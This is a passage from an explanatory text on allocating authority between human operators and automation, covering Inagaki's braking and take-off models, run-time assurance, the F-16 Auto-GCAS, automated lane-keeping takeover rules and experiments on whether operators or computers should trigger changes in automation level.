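Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested how drivers reacted to warnings and automatic action in simulator experiments in 2007 and 2008, both when drivers needed to brake and when a lane change was unsafe. Warnings were less effective than automatic action at preventing accidents in both situations, because some drivers disregarded them. Drivers accepted automatic braking well, but they did not fully accept hard protection, which stopped them from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a computer that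 does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

The drivers objected to hard protection even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. They would presumably like it even less if it sometimes intervened when it shouldn't. Acceptance affects safety as well as comfort, because a system can't prevent accidents if the driver has switched it off.

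Soft protection lets a pilot override the computer by pushing harder on the controls, which works only if the computer gives way. The autopilot did the opposite before an Airbus crashed at Nagoya in 1994. The pilot had unintentionally ordered it to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to descend without properly cancelling the order. The autopilot treated his push on the controls as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger command to climb, and he responded by pushing harder.

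The computer also has to infer the driver's intention early, which is harder than detecting a foot on the brake. Drivers who are staying in their lane would find unnecessary warnings annoying, but they might not notice a stiffer wheel, because they would feel it only when they steered. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that designers would also have trouble finding one limit for a "safe" gap that suits every driver, because drivers differ in skill and in the risks they accept.

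### Authority that changes during a take-off

Inagaki's analysis of engine failure during take-off shows that the best decision-maker can change within seconds. The crew know the decision speed, V1, before every take-off. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop on the runway. If it fails once the aircraft has reached V1, the aircraft could run off the end of the runway while trying to stop, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

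This rule is simple to state, but the pilot may have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to stop. The engine sensor can give a false alert, and other events, such as a burst tyre or a bird strike, can resemble an engine failure.

In Inagaki's model, the pilot judges the alert correct, judges it false, or hesitates. A hesitating pilot follows one of two policies, assuming either that the engine has failed or that it is working. Inagaki assigns a loss to each of three mistakes: an unnecessary stop, an inappropriate take-off followed by an emergency landing, and a late stop that ends in an overrun. Inagaki then calculates the expected loss for the automated system and for the pilot under each policy, given that an alert has sounded.

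| When the alert sounds | Who has the lower expected loss |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot, even allowing for delay or error |
| Nearer V1, when a pilot who does not hesitate can still begin to stop in time | It depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1, when only the automated system can begin to stop in time | It depends on the circumstances |
| So close to V1 that neither can begin to stop in time | The automated system |

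At low speed, the pilot probably has an advantage because there is time to consider whether the alert is false, and a late stop still ends on the runway. At the last moment before V1, the best action is to continue, and hesitation or a mistaken attempt to stop can cause an overrun. From the first row to the last, the pilot has less time and a late stop becomes more dangerous, even if the sensor becomes no more reliable.

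In the third row, only the automated system can stop the aircraft in time, but it does not always have the lower expected loss because it may respond to a false alert. Its speed alone is therefore not enough reason to give it authority.

In all four cases, a pilot who hesitates does at least as well by assuming the engine is working as by assuming it has failed. This result applies only to the penalties and probabilities covered by the model, and does not give pilots a general reason to distrust alerts.

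Inagaki concluded in 2000 that authority over the decision should shift between the computer and the pilot depending on the situation. Giving either one permanent authority would lead to a higher expected loss in some of these cases.

He also examined whether a better display could make the transfer unnecessary. When the usual message, "Engine failure", appears, the pilot must work out whether to stop (before V1) or continue (after V1). A display showing "Go" or "Abort" removes this step. In the model, the pilot's expected loss with this display equals the automated system's in the last row.

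Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found experimentally that a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than the usual caution. Because "Abort" can be correct when it appears and wrong a second later, they also proposed a display that shows how long a message remains valid.

In another experiment that year, the same researchers tested whether better messages were enough. They used a twin-engine aircraft simulator and varied the display, the timing of the alert and the allocation of authority. Either people had full authority, or the computer could take over and continue the take-off when it judged that a person could no longer begin to stop before V1. The direct messages helped people decide correctly, but some overruns still occurred when people had full authority, while none occurred when the computer could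 take over.

This supports the model's main conclusion, because people need time to read and follow even correct advice. But the absence of overruns in a simulator is weak evidence about rare computer errors. For example, if 300 simulated take-offs produced no overruns, the 95% upper confidence bound on the overrun rate would still be 1%.

### Experiments on who should initiate a change

The laboratory experiments on adaptive automation described earlier gave mixed results, and those that favoured the computer involved fatigue or sudden changes in workload. The expected-value rule is compatible with these results. People who have time to choose can use information about their own workload that the computer lacks, but tired or suddenly overloaded people are more likely to miss the moment when they need help. The experiments do not provide values for the rule because they mostly measured task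 performance, not how often reallocations were badly timed or how much harm the badly timed ones caused.

In 2001, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency in a pressurised water reactor in which a steam generator tube has ruptured. Part of the procedure is to shut off the coolant in a particular pipe, which involves sending a command to a valve and then checking its state. They assigned these tasks to the operator or the computer at levels 5, 6 and 7, and varied the reliability of both.

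Level 6, at which the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time, had the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the operator, produced the least mental workload. A designer therefore has to decide whether a faster response or a lower mental workload matters more before choosing the best level. Applying the ranking to another procedure would be risky because it depends on the estimated length and difficulty of each task in this one.

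### What should happen if nobody answers

If the person doesn't reply, the computer doesn't act at level 5 but does at level 6. A designer choosing between these levels should ask whether acting or not acting would be safer if the person were distracted, asleep or too busy to reply.

In emergency braking, the driver's failure to respond is often part of the danger, so there is a good case for letting the computer continue without a response. Returning a task to a person is different. Inagaki imagines a car that steers itself within its lane and detects that the driver has not been steering actively for a while. The computer decides that the driver should take over again to become more alert.

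At level 5, the car asks the driver whether it should return the steering, and keeps steering if the driver is too drowsy to answer. At level 6, it announces that it will return the steering in a few seconds, and does so unless the driver objects. At level 7, it returns the steering and then tells the driver. At level 8 or above, it may not tell the driver, who may notice the change only as the car approaches the edge of the lane.

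The evidence that the driver needs to be more active also suggests that the driver may be unfit to steer. A computer can have good reason to take control from an unresponsive driver, but that reason does not justify handing control back. This argues for level 5 when returning the task, even in a car that should have level 6 or 6.5 for emergency braking.

### When errors are connected

The formulas multiply probabilities as if errors were independent, which is more reasonable for some pairs of errors than for others. A fault in a brake-pedal sensor has little to do with whether radar detects the car ahead. But fog may hide that car from both a camera and the driver, so the computer may work worst when the driver most needs it.

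Suppose 20 of the 100 unsafe situations in the braking example occur in fog, where the computer recognises only half of them and drivers respond in time to only 40% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents about 87 accidents instead of 97, and a warning prevents about 66 instead of 78. The original figures were too high for both designs, but the difference between them changes only from 19 to 21. So the comparison can be more robust than either estimate, though this depends on how strongly fog affects the drivers.

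In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Sorkin and Woods modelled a person and an automated monitor that observe partly correlated, noisy information. Designers usually set the automated monitor's threshold for the best balance of its own detections and false alarms. They found that this setting does not give the best performance for the person and the monitor together, because their combined performance depends heavily on how the person uses the alerts.

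False warnings can also push the driver's response rate below the assumed 80%. In the braking example, the computer gives about 980 false warnings for every 97 correct ones because unsafe occasions are so rare. Drivers who learn that about 10 out of 11 warnings are false may stop responding to most of them. If the response rate fell to 50%, warnings would prevent only about 49 accidents, making the warning design weaker than the original calculation suggests.

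In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) asked subjects to rate their trust in automation that performed safety actions without allowing them to intervene. Trust did not decline when the automation was completely reliable, but it tended to fall when highly reliable automation made occasional errors. Subjects also lost trust when they disagreed with the automation and it was right. A driver can therefore lose confidence in automatic braking because of its correct actions as well as its mistakes, and may then switch it off if the car allows this.

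### Uncertain rates and disputed costs

The break-even point depends on error rates that are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a computer misjudges fewer than one safe situation in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 representative safe situations without an error. If the true rate is one in 500 rather than one in 1,000, the highest acceptable extra harm from a false braking falls from 1/50 to 1/100 of the harm from an accident. Error rates for people are also hard to establish, because volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen, while drivers on the road may go years without needing emergency braking.

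When a rate is uncertain, a designer can first calculate the break-even point, the rate at which automatic braking stops being the better choice. If automatic braking is better at every plausible rate, the designer doesn't need to know the exact one. If the break-even point falls within the plausible range, someone still has to make a judgement, and reporting a precise expected value would hide that.

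People may disagree about how to weigh the harms of errors even when they agree on the error rates. Automatic braking may protect the occupants of one car while its false activations endanger people in the car behind. Comparing total injuries assumes that preventing an injury to one person can compensate for causing an injury to another. Some people will accept this if the total falls, but others will give extra weight to injuries that the automation causes, especially because the driver behind never chose to use it.

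For these reasons, the calculation still requires judgement. But critics can identify the number or value they dispute and see whether changing it would alter the decision, which they cannot do with the general claim that humans should have authority.

### Responsibility without authority

A design can reduce accidents but treat the operator unfairly. Billings and Woods argued that pilots need authority because they must answer for the safety of the flight. If a computer takes that authority but the law and the employer still hold the pilot responsible, the pilot must answer for a decision that someone else designed the computer to make.

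Leaving formal authority with a person does not necessarily solve this. Inagaki and Sheridan note that even someone who understands the situation perfectly may lack the time to act, and they question whether it is wise to blame that person merely because they had full authority. For example, a car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact, and a driver who cannot respond in time has no practical way to use that authority.

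The law can make the mismatch worse. Inagaki and Sheridan quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which required drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. They observe that if this means the human must always be in control, automatic braking is not allowed, even when the driver has failed to brake. Yet they consider automatic braking indispensable for avoiding some accidents. Their formulas support the weaker claim that it prevents more accidents than warnings do when some drivers do not respond. Whether it is worth permitting also depends on the false interventions.

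When authority moves from the driver to the computer, responsibility can move to the computer's designers. The people who design an automatic brake decide in advance how much evidence it needs before braking and how many false brakings are acceptable. They have time to examine those choices, unlike a driver with two seconds left, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for the results. The driver can still be responsible for what the driver controls, such as speed, distance from the car ahead and whether to use the system in unsuitable conditions.

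This division is clearest with hard protection, because the driver cannot override it. With soft protection or a veto, an investigator has to ask whether the person had enough time and information to use the override. The pilots at Amsterdam, for instance, could push the throttles forward, but nobody had told them what a false radio height would do to the autothrottle. Having an override should not by itself make a person responsible for the computer's mistake if they had no reason or no time to use it.

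## Limiting what a faulty trigger can do

Some reallocations will be wrong, no matter who has authority over them. Designers can reduce the harm by restricting how far the computer may act on a wrong decision and by choosing in advance what takes over when something fails. The drawback of most of these restrictions is that they may also limit how much the computer can help when its decision is right.

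### A simple controller behind a complex one

Run-time assurance means checking a system's behaviour while it operates, in addition to testing it beforehand. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, and now also use it with controllers trained by machine learning. It works like this:

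1. A complex controller runs the system. It performs well, but nobody has been able to verify it fully.
2. A simpler monitor repeatedly compares the state of the system with a safety boundary. Inside the boundary, a fallback controller can still keep the system safe.
3. If the complex controller is about to take the system across the boundary, the monitor switches to the fallback, which is simple enough for engineers to verify.
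4. The fallback brings the system to a safe and stable state. In the version that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, the monitor then returns control to the complex controller.

The monitor is itself a critical-event trigger and can fail like any other. The complex controller may act only while the conditions for safety hold. The advantage is that the safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback, which can be small programs, instead of the controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) takes this approach because realistic learning systems cannot yet be completely verified.

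Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 2 metres to stop. The monitor and the brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond, during which the robot travels another 0.6 metres. Its position reading may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch to braking when the reading is 2.8 metres from the wall. If it does, the robot stops in time, whatever commands the complex controller was giving.

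This guarantee depends on four conditions:

- **The boundary is correct.** If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it may still be moving at 1.4 metres per second when it reaches the wall.
- **The sensors are trustworthy.** If the robot is 2 metres closer to the wall than its reading shows, the monitor switches when only 0.8 metres remain, and the robot travels most of that distance before it begins to brake.
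- **There is enough time.** A person who steps out one metre ahead is already too close for the robot to stop.
- **The fallback is safe.** Hard braking may topple a tall load.

Run-time assurance therefore protects against errors in the complex controller, including coding errors and strange outputs from a trained model, but not against errors in the boundary, in any sensor the monitor relies on, or in the fallback.

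Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) tested a Simplex design on a path-following mobile robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and when the complex controller was trained to imitate examples. This is good evidence that the switching works, but only against the faults they chose.

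A cautious boundary restricts the complex controller more than necessary when conditions are good. If the warehouse designer always assumes a wet floor, the monitor has to switch 4.8 metres from the wall instead of 2.8, so the complex controller loses the use of 2 metres of floor even when it is dry. Jäger and colleagues reduce this loss by calculating the boundary for current conditions during operation and by choosing among several fallback controllers. But if the computer mistakes a wet floor for a dry one, it will set the boundary too close to the wall.

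Avoiding an immediate danger may also cause trouble later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that run-time checks have mostly covered collisions, road edges and single manoeuvres. A command can pass all of these checks and still leave the vehicle unable to complete its route within its remaining budget. Similarly, in adaptive automation, a monitor that checks only the vehicle's motion would not detect that the computer had taken over a task the operator was managing well.

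### How Auto-GCAS decides to take over

Auto-GCAS, the US Air Force's ground collision avoidance system, applies similar reasoning to a human pilot. The pilot flies the aircraft, the computer checks whether a recovery is still possible, and a simple automatic manoeuvre takes over just before it is too late. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, describe the steps:

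1. The navigation system places the aircraft over a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. The recovery is always a roll to wings-level followed by a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
3. The computer scans the map ahead. The scanned area is usually shaped like a fan and bends into a turn. The computer divides it into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain.
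4. If any part of the predicted recovery path touches this terrain profile, the computer requests the recovery, known as a fly-up.
5. The flight controls carry out the manoeuvre. Once the aircraft is clear of the threat, the pilot gets control back.

Step 2 predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery, not its present course. A pilot can therefore dive straight at the ground without triggering the system, as long as a pull-up started at that moment would still clear the terrain.

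Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and they had to do so early enough for the pilot to react. Griffin and colleagues report that this often produced so many unnecessary warnings that pilots learned to ignore them. Other pilots missed the warnings because they were disoriented, overloaded or unconscious. An automatic recovery, like automatic braking, can start later than a warning because it doesn't have to leave time for a person to react.

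*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the developers measured how late an automatic recovery should start. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The results showed that pilots would not regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it started at most 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

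Those 1.5 seconds also became the allowance for errors. The computer has to start early enough to make up for inaccuracies in the position, the map and the model of the aircraft, but not so early that it interferes. At 500 knots, an aircraft travels about 1,270 feet in 1.5 seconds. Waiting this long limits one kind of false trigger, in which the computer takes over from a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. But if the errors add up to more than the allowance, the recovery starts too late to prevent a collision.

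### Doing no harm before preventing a crash

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements for Auto-GCAS in order of precedence. The system must not cause an accident, must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission, and must prevent collisions with the ground. If preventing a collision might conflict with either of the first two requirements, the system becomes inactive.

The order makes sense because most flying hours contain no imminent collision, so a false fly-up has far more opportunities to occur than a correct one. In close formation or near the ground, an unexpected 5 g pull-up could itself cause an accident. The designers put the final step, moving the controls, in redundant computers. Some of the earlier steps may run on equipment without a backup, so integrity monitors check that equipment and determine whether a fly-up would be safe. When the monitors detect an equipment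 fault, they keep it from causing a false fly-up by making the system inactive, which also means the system can't prevent a real collision.

A crash in Michigan on 8 December 2020 shows how such a gap can arise. An F-16 pilot became disoriented at night in cloud and died when the aircraft hit the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that when the aircraft was in a 45-degree dive at 7,500 feet, an immediate 7 g pull with idle thrust and speed brakes open would have levelled it within about 2,000 feet. The aircraft did not have Auto-GCAS, only a function that warns the pilot. That function gave no warning because it relied on a radar altimeter on the underside of the aircraft, which could not measure height in such extreme attitudes.

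Auto-GCAS would not have had that weakness, because it uses the aircraft's position and a map. But this aircraft was receiving no satellite position, and the pilot had been trying to realign its inertial navigation system in flight. If Auto-GCAS had been installed, its integrity monitors might have kept it inactive. The board also named the degraded satellite system as a substantial contributing factor in the accident. A single navigation fault could therefore help disorient a pilot and also disable the protection against disorientation, a common-cause failure affecting both the person and the computer.

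Three years later, another F-16 crashed near Kunsan in South Korea after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather. According to the Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*, the failure left the pilot without the primary flight and navigation instruments. The account doesn't specify whether Auto-GCAS was installed or active.

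### The pilot's override

Pilots can override Auto-GCAS, according to the manufacturer's description (Lockheed Martin, *Auto GCAS*), and can also turn it off (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). An override lets an alert pilot stop a false fly-up, but a disoriented pilot can also use it to stop a correct one.

The test team at first let pilots override the automatic ground collision avoidance system at any time, because pilots were adamant about keeping final authority, but testing changed their minds. In *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, a page by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, the NASA engineer Mark Skoog explains that even a slight override in the wrong direction took aircraft below the test's minimum altitude. An input of 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet. When a system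 waits until the last moment to act, almost any interference with the recovery takes more height than the aircraft can spare.

Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers on the Auto-GCAS project for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in the system. Most (80%) chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the person, as did 65% of the test pilots in a companion study. Both groups were small and knew the system unusually well, so other pilots may be less willing to accept that much automation.

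Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most for their trust. The pilots also liked two arrowheads on the head-up display that move toward each other as a fly-up approaches. The arrowheads can prevent surprise, but the researchers warn that pilots might use them to judge how close to the ground they can fly. A pilot who believes the system will always save them may take more risks, but the design assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had it.

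### What the record of saves shows

In one case, an F-16 student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor radioed him to recover. *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article by Shapiro, reports that the student was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. No warning could have helped him, because he could not have responded to it.

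Lockheed Martin credits Auto-GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it predates the latest save. Shapiro quotes an Air Force forecast that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, so it has already saved more pilots than expected.

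These are strong results for a system that takes control from its operator, but a count of saves omits unwanted fly-ups and crashes in which the system was inactive or acted too late. The laboratory also states that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in collisions of this type. Lyons and colleagues give the same figure as a design aim based on past accidents, so it should not be read as a success rate measured in service.

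Flight tests provide better evidence for the recovery manoeuvre than for the decision to start it. According to Shapiro, the tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If these fly-ups were representative and independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 560. But pilots in such tests deliberately flew towards the ground, so the results give little evidence about false fly-ups in ordinary flying.

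Unwanted activations remained a concern after 2010. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes later changes that engineers made to the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers to widen the protection and reduce potential nuisance activations. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* reported that the service was still expanding and upgrading the system.

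### Where a task should go after a fault

Auto-GCAS leaves the pilot in control when it becomes inactive, which is reasonable because the pilot was already flying. Choosing a fallback is harder if a computer was doing the task when the fault appeared. The system can hand the task to the operator, switch to a simpler automatic mode, or stop entirely.

O'Hara and Higgins describe people as the last line of defence when automation degrades or fails. Handing the task to a person contains a fault in the automation but does not stop errors the person makes because of the sudden change, as on Air France flight 447. The person may also take over a system that is already in trouble. Inagaki gives the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific near San Francisco in 1985. One of its right-hand engines failed at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot kept the aircraft under control by lowering the left wing. When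 the captain disconnected the autopilot, this correction ended and the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. He did not regain control until 9,500 feet. The captain had chosen to take over, but a computer that disconnected itself could leave a pilot with the same problem.

A simpler automatic mode avoids the sudden handover and protects against faults in the functions it leaves out, but not against faults in anything it still uses. For example, when an airliner loses its airspeed readings, a computer could in principle hold a steady nose angle and thrust for a while, since neither requires a measured airspeed. It would still need correct attitude data, and a fixed setting would not suit all weather.

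For many machines, stopping is the best fallback. A factory robot can usually cut power to its motors, and a train can brake. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying until somebody can land it. A nuclear reactor can shut down, but its fuel still produces heat and needs cooling long afterwards. Designers of such systems rely more on a working simpler mode or a prepared operator.

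### Ten seconds for the driver

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the car to stop if the driver does not take over when asked. The first version, from 2021, covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h. When the system can no longer continue, it issues a transition demand, a signal that the driver must take back control. The signal must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, turning on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

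The car must wait at least ten seconds after the start of the demand before beginning this manoeuvre, unless a severe fault allows it to begin at once. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. The automation therefore has to keep the car safe for about 19 seconds and 520 metres after deciding that it cannot continue.

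For an event that the system can predict, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires the system to issue a demand early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. The calculation is the same as for the warehouse robot, except that the distance the car travels during the driver's ten seconds is added to the stopping distance.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the controls, but not all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower when they had been reading. The average was about 3 seconds in the earlier studies Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, many of them about urgent situations.

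Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014), another simulator study, that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed over control. A driver who takes the wheel within 3 seconds may therefore still steer poorly for another half a minute.

The minimum-risk manoeuvre protects against a driver who doesn't respond, because the car stops instead of handing control to someone who may be asleep. But a driver who responds too soon can still cancel the manoeuvre by taking control before understanding the traffic. Although a car stopped in a motorway lane is safer than one that nobody is steering, other drivers may hit it. If the fault has disabled the sensors the car needs to stay in its lane, the car may also be unable to complete the manoeuvre safely.

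### Limits on size, duration and repetition

Designers can also restrict the action itself, so that a false trigger does less damage before anyone detects it.

| Limit on | What it contains | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an action | A wrong command that would move the controls too far | An emergency that needs a stronger response |
| Duration of an action | A wrong command that continues because the input is stuck | An emergency that lasts longer than the limit |
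| Number of repetitions | A false reading that sets off the same action again and again | A further real emergency after the last permitted action |

The first two limits work together. Suppose a car's automatic brakes slow it at 6 m/s². A false braking of half a second reduces its speed by 3 m/s, or about 11 km/h, which the driver behind can probably cope with. A false braking of two seconds reduces it by 43 km/h. A half-second limit would make false triggers much less dangerous, but it would also restrict braking in real emergencies. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to stop at this rate. With the limit, it would still be moving at 12 m/s when the automatic braking ended, and the driver would have to stop it.

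Requiring more evidence for stronger actions can reduce this conflict. For example, the car could brake for half a second on radar data alone and continue only if a camera also detects the obstacle. A false radar reading alone would then cause only half a second of braking, and the car could still brake fully for an obstacle that both sensors detect. However, it would also stop braking after half a second for a real obstacle that only the radar can detect, such as one in fog.

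Automation with no limit on the size of its actions can follow an outdated plan to a dangerous extreme. Inagaki describes the crash of an Airbus A330 on a test flight at Toulouse in 1994. The autopilot had planned its climb to 2,000 feet when both engines were working and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute. The crew then reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure, and the aircraft could then climb at only 2,000 feet per minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to achieve the original climb rate. That mode had no limit on the nose angle, which reached 31.6° before the captain disconnected the autopilot, too late to recover. A limit would have slowed the loss of speed and given the crew more time to find the problem, although the plan would still have been wrong.

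The designers of Auto-GCAS faced the opposite problem on older F-16s, whose flight controls limit how strongly the autopilot can act. Griffin and colleagues explain that the designers bypassed this limit by adding the fly-up commands to the signals from the pilot's stick and pedals. This lets Auto-GCAS perform a full recovery, but it also removes a safeguard against a wrong fly-up. The design therefore depends more on the integrity monitors and on four new processor modules, one in each redundant branch of the flight control computer, that exchange data to detect failures.

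Limiting the size of each action is not enough if the computer can keep repeating it. Five harmless 2° movements of a control surface add up to 10° if the surface is not returned between them. The revised MCAS on the 737 MAX therefore acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Even then, a faulty sensor reading that swings back and forth across the threshold could trigger a new action each time. The designer can keep these actions from adding up to a dangerous movement by limiting the total movement as well as the number of actions.

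Backup computers need to share that total. If each computer counts only its own actions, every switch to a backup resets the limit. On Qantas flight 72, a second computer took over and repeated the first one's wrong action. Sharing the total prevents the reset but creates a common-cause failure, because an error in the total could stop all the computers from acting in a real emergency.

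## Designing the operator's part

Limits on a trigger's actions work even if the operator never notices a fault. The last protection is the operator, who can stop or reverse a wrong reallocation. How well they can do this depends on when the computer involves them, what it shows them and what they have practised.

### Initiate, approve or veto

Designers can give the operator one of three roles in a reallocation. The operator can start every change, which researchers call *adaptable* automation. The computer can propose a change and wait for approval (level 5), or announce it and go ahead unless the operator objects in time (level 6).

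| Arrangement | Operator's work | If the operator doesn't respond | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator starts every change | Notice the need, choose a change and order it | Nothing changes | Help comes late or never |
| Operator approves | Judge and answer every proposal | Nothing changes | A needed change waits, or the operator approves a wrong one out of habit |
| Operator may veto | Judge every announcement and stop the wrong ones in time | The computer makes the change | A wrong change goes through unopposed |

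When the system misses a trigger, the operator has no proposal to approve or veto, so both designs also need a way for the operator to start a change.

The overload classifier described earlier, which was right in 90% of time windows, can be used to compare approval with a veto. If the operator is overloaded 5% of the time, it produces 54 correct triggers and 114 false ones in ten hours. Suppose the operator manages to respond to half of the triggers when overloaded and to 95% of them otherwise, and judges nine out of ten correctly. (These figures are invented.)

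| Arrangement | Needed changes made, out of 54 | Unneeded changes made, out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 24 | 11 |
| Veto | 51 | 17 |

The veto is much better here, because a false overload trigger comes when the operator is not overloaded and usually has time to object. But this depends on the operator paying attention. If the operator responds to only half of the false announcements, the veto design makes 63 unneeded changes and the approval design only 6. The veto doesn't have this advantage with a terrain trigger, because a wrong altitude reading can come at the busiest moment of a flight.

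The time limit for a veto is also a compromise. Ten seconds gives the operator a better chance to catch a mistake than three, but it delays every correct reallocation by ten seconds.

The operator can also decide in advance. O'Hara and Higgins describe Playbook, an interface for controlling several unmanned vehicles, in which the operator selects a prepared "play" that specifies what the person and the automation will each do. In a 2005 experiment, Parasuraman and others found that people completed more missions successfully, and faster, with Playbook than with an interface that offered only one level of control. The benefit shrank as the number of vehicles grew. Deciding in advance partly answers Rouse's objection that an overloaded person has no attention left to call for help, because the operator can make the decisions during a quiet period. However, these decisions cover only situations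 that somebody anticipated.

Researchers disagree about which arrangement should be the default. In 2007, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended that adaptive systems should at first ask permission for a change or announce one that the operator can override, with exceptions for specific safety responses. In 2009, Steinhauser and colleagues proposed that the system should control the adaptation and the person step in when it fails to recognise new conditions. O'Hara and Higgins prefer the first, more cautious approach because it is still difficult to measure an operator's state reliably in a working control room.

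### Experiments on who should choose

Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) trained 36 people for three hours on a simulation of a highly automated process plant, then tested them for four hours in noise and in quiet. The level of automation depended on events in one group and on the participant's performance in another, while participants in the third group chose it themselves. No group clearly performed better, but participants who chose the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident.

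Equal performance favours operator choice, because that design has no automatic trigger that can fail. However, people may not use the choice. Sauer and other colleagues also tested 60 people on the same kind of simulation with three forms of operator control. Participants could change the level of automation freely, were prompted to consider a change, or had to make a choice. All three forms helped them cope with noise, partly because they chose more automation when it was noisy, and the forced choice had a marginal advantage. A computer that only prompts still needs a rule for when to do so, but a badly timed prompt just distracts operators briefly and leaves them in control of the task.

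Other results favour the computer. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues ran two experiments in which a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control. In one, a computer made the switches using participants' brain waves, and in the other, participants made them. Participants with control did worse at a resource management task and reported a higher workload. People using the computer-controlled system were also more aware of their gauge settings, but that comparison was between the two experiments, so differences between the groups could explain part of it.

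Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 empirical studies, most of them on driving or aerospace. Performance tended to be better when the computer chose the level of automation, while trust and awareness of the situation tended to be higher when the person did. The results on workload conflicted. Operators with a choice used automation sparingly and changed its level as little as possible, which left them with a poor understanding of how it behaved. Saghafian and colleagues warn that such operators may not see that they need help until it is too late.

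*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) shows why no single way of controlling automation is likely to be best on every measure. In its factory experiment, 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot whose speed was fixed, adjusted automatically to how close the person was, or changed when the person pressed a button. People worked fastest and were most absorbed in the task with the self-adjusting robot. The buttons gave them more autonomy but made the work more demanding. Distance is also much easier to measure than workload, so the success of a distance-based trigger is weak evidence that a trigger would work if it had to estimate the operator's state.

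*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of consent. In it, 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flying hours did four simulated cockpit tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. When a computer model calculated that a pilot's workload was too high, the system either took over a task or suggested that the pilot hand it over. Each pilot tried both versions, with and without a display that explained the automation's state and reasons.

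Pilots understood the situation much better when they made the handover themselves. The extra decision did not significantly change their overall workload, which agrees with Clamann's finding that asking for consent may do less harm than designers expect.

The report also concludes that voluntary handovers improved trust, but its evidence is weaker than this suggests. Pilots' ratings of the automation did not differ significantly between voluntary and forced handovers. The evidence for improved trust came mostly from eye tracking, which showed that pilots spent less time looking at automated tasks after a voluntary handover. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but it could equally be complacency, because looking less is appropriate only if the automation is reliable enough to be left alone.

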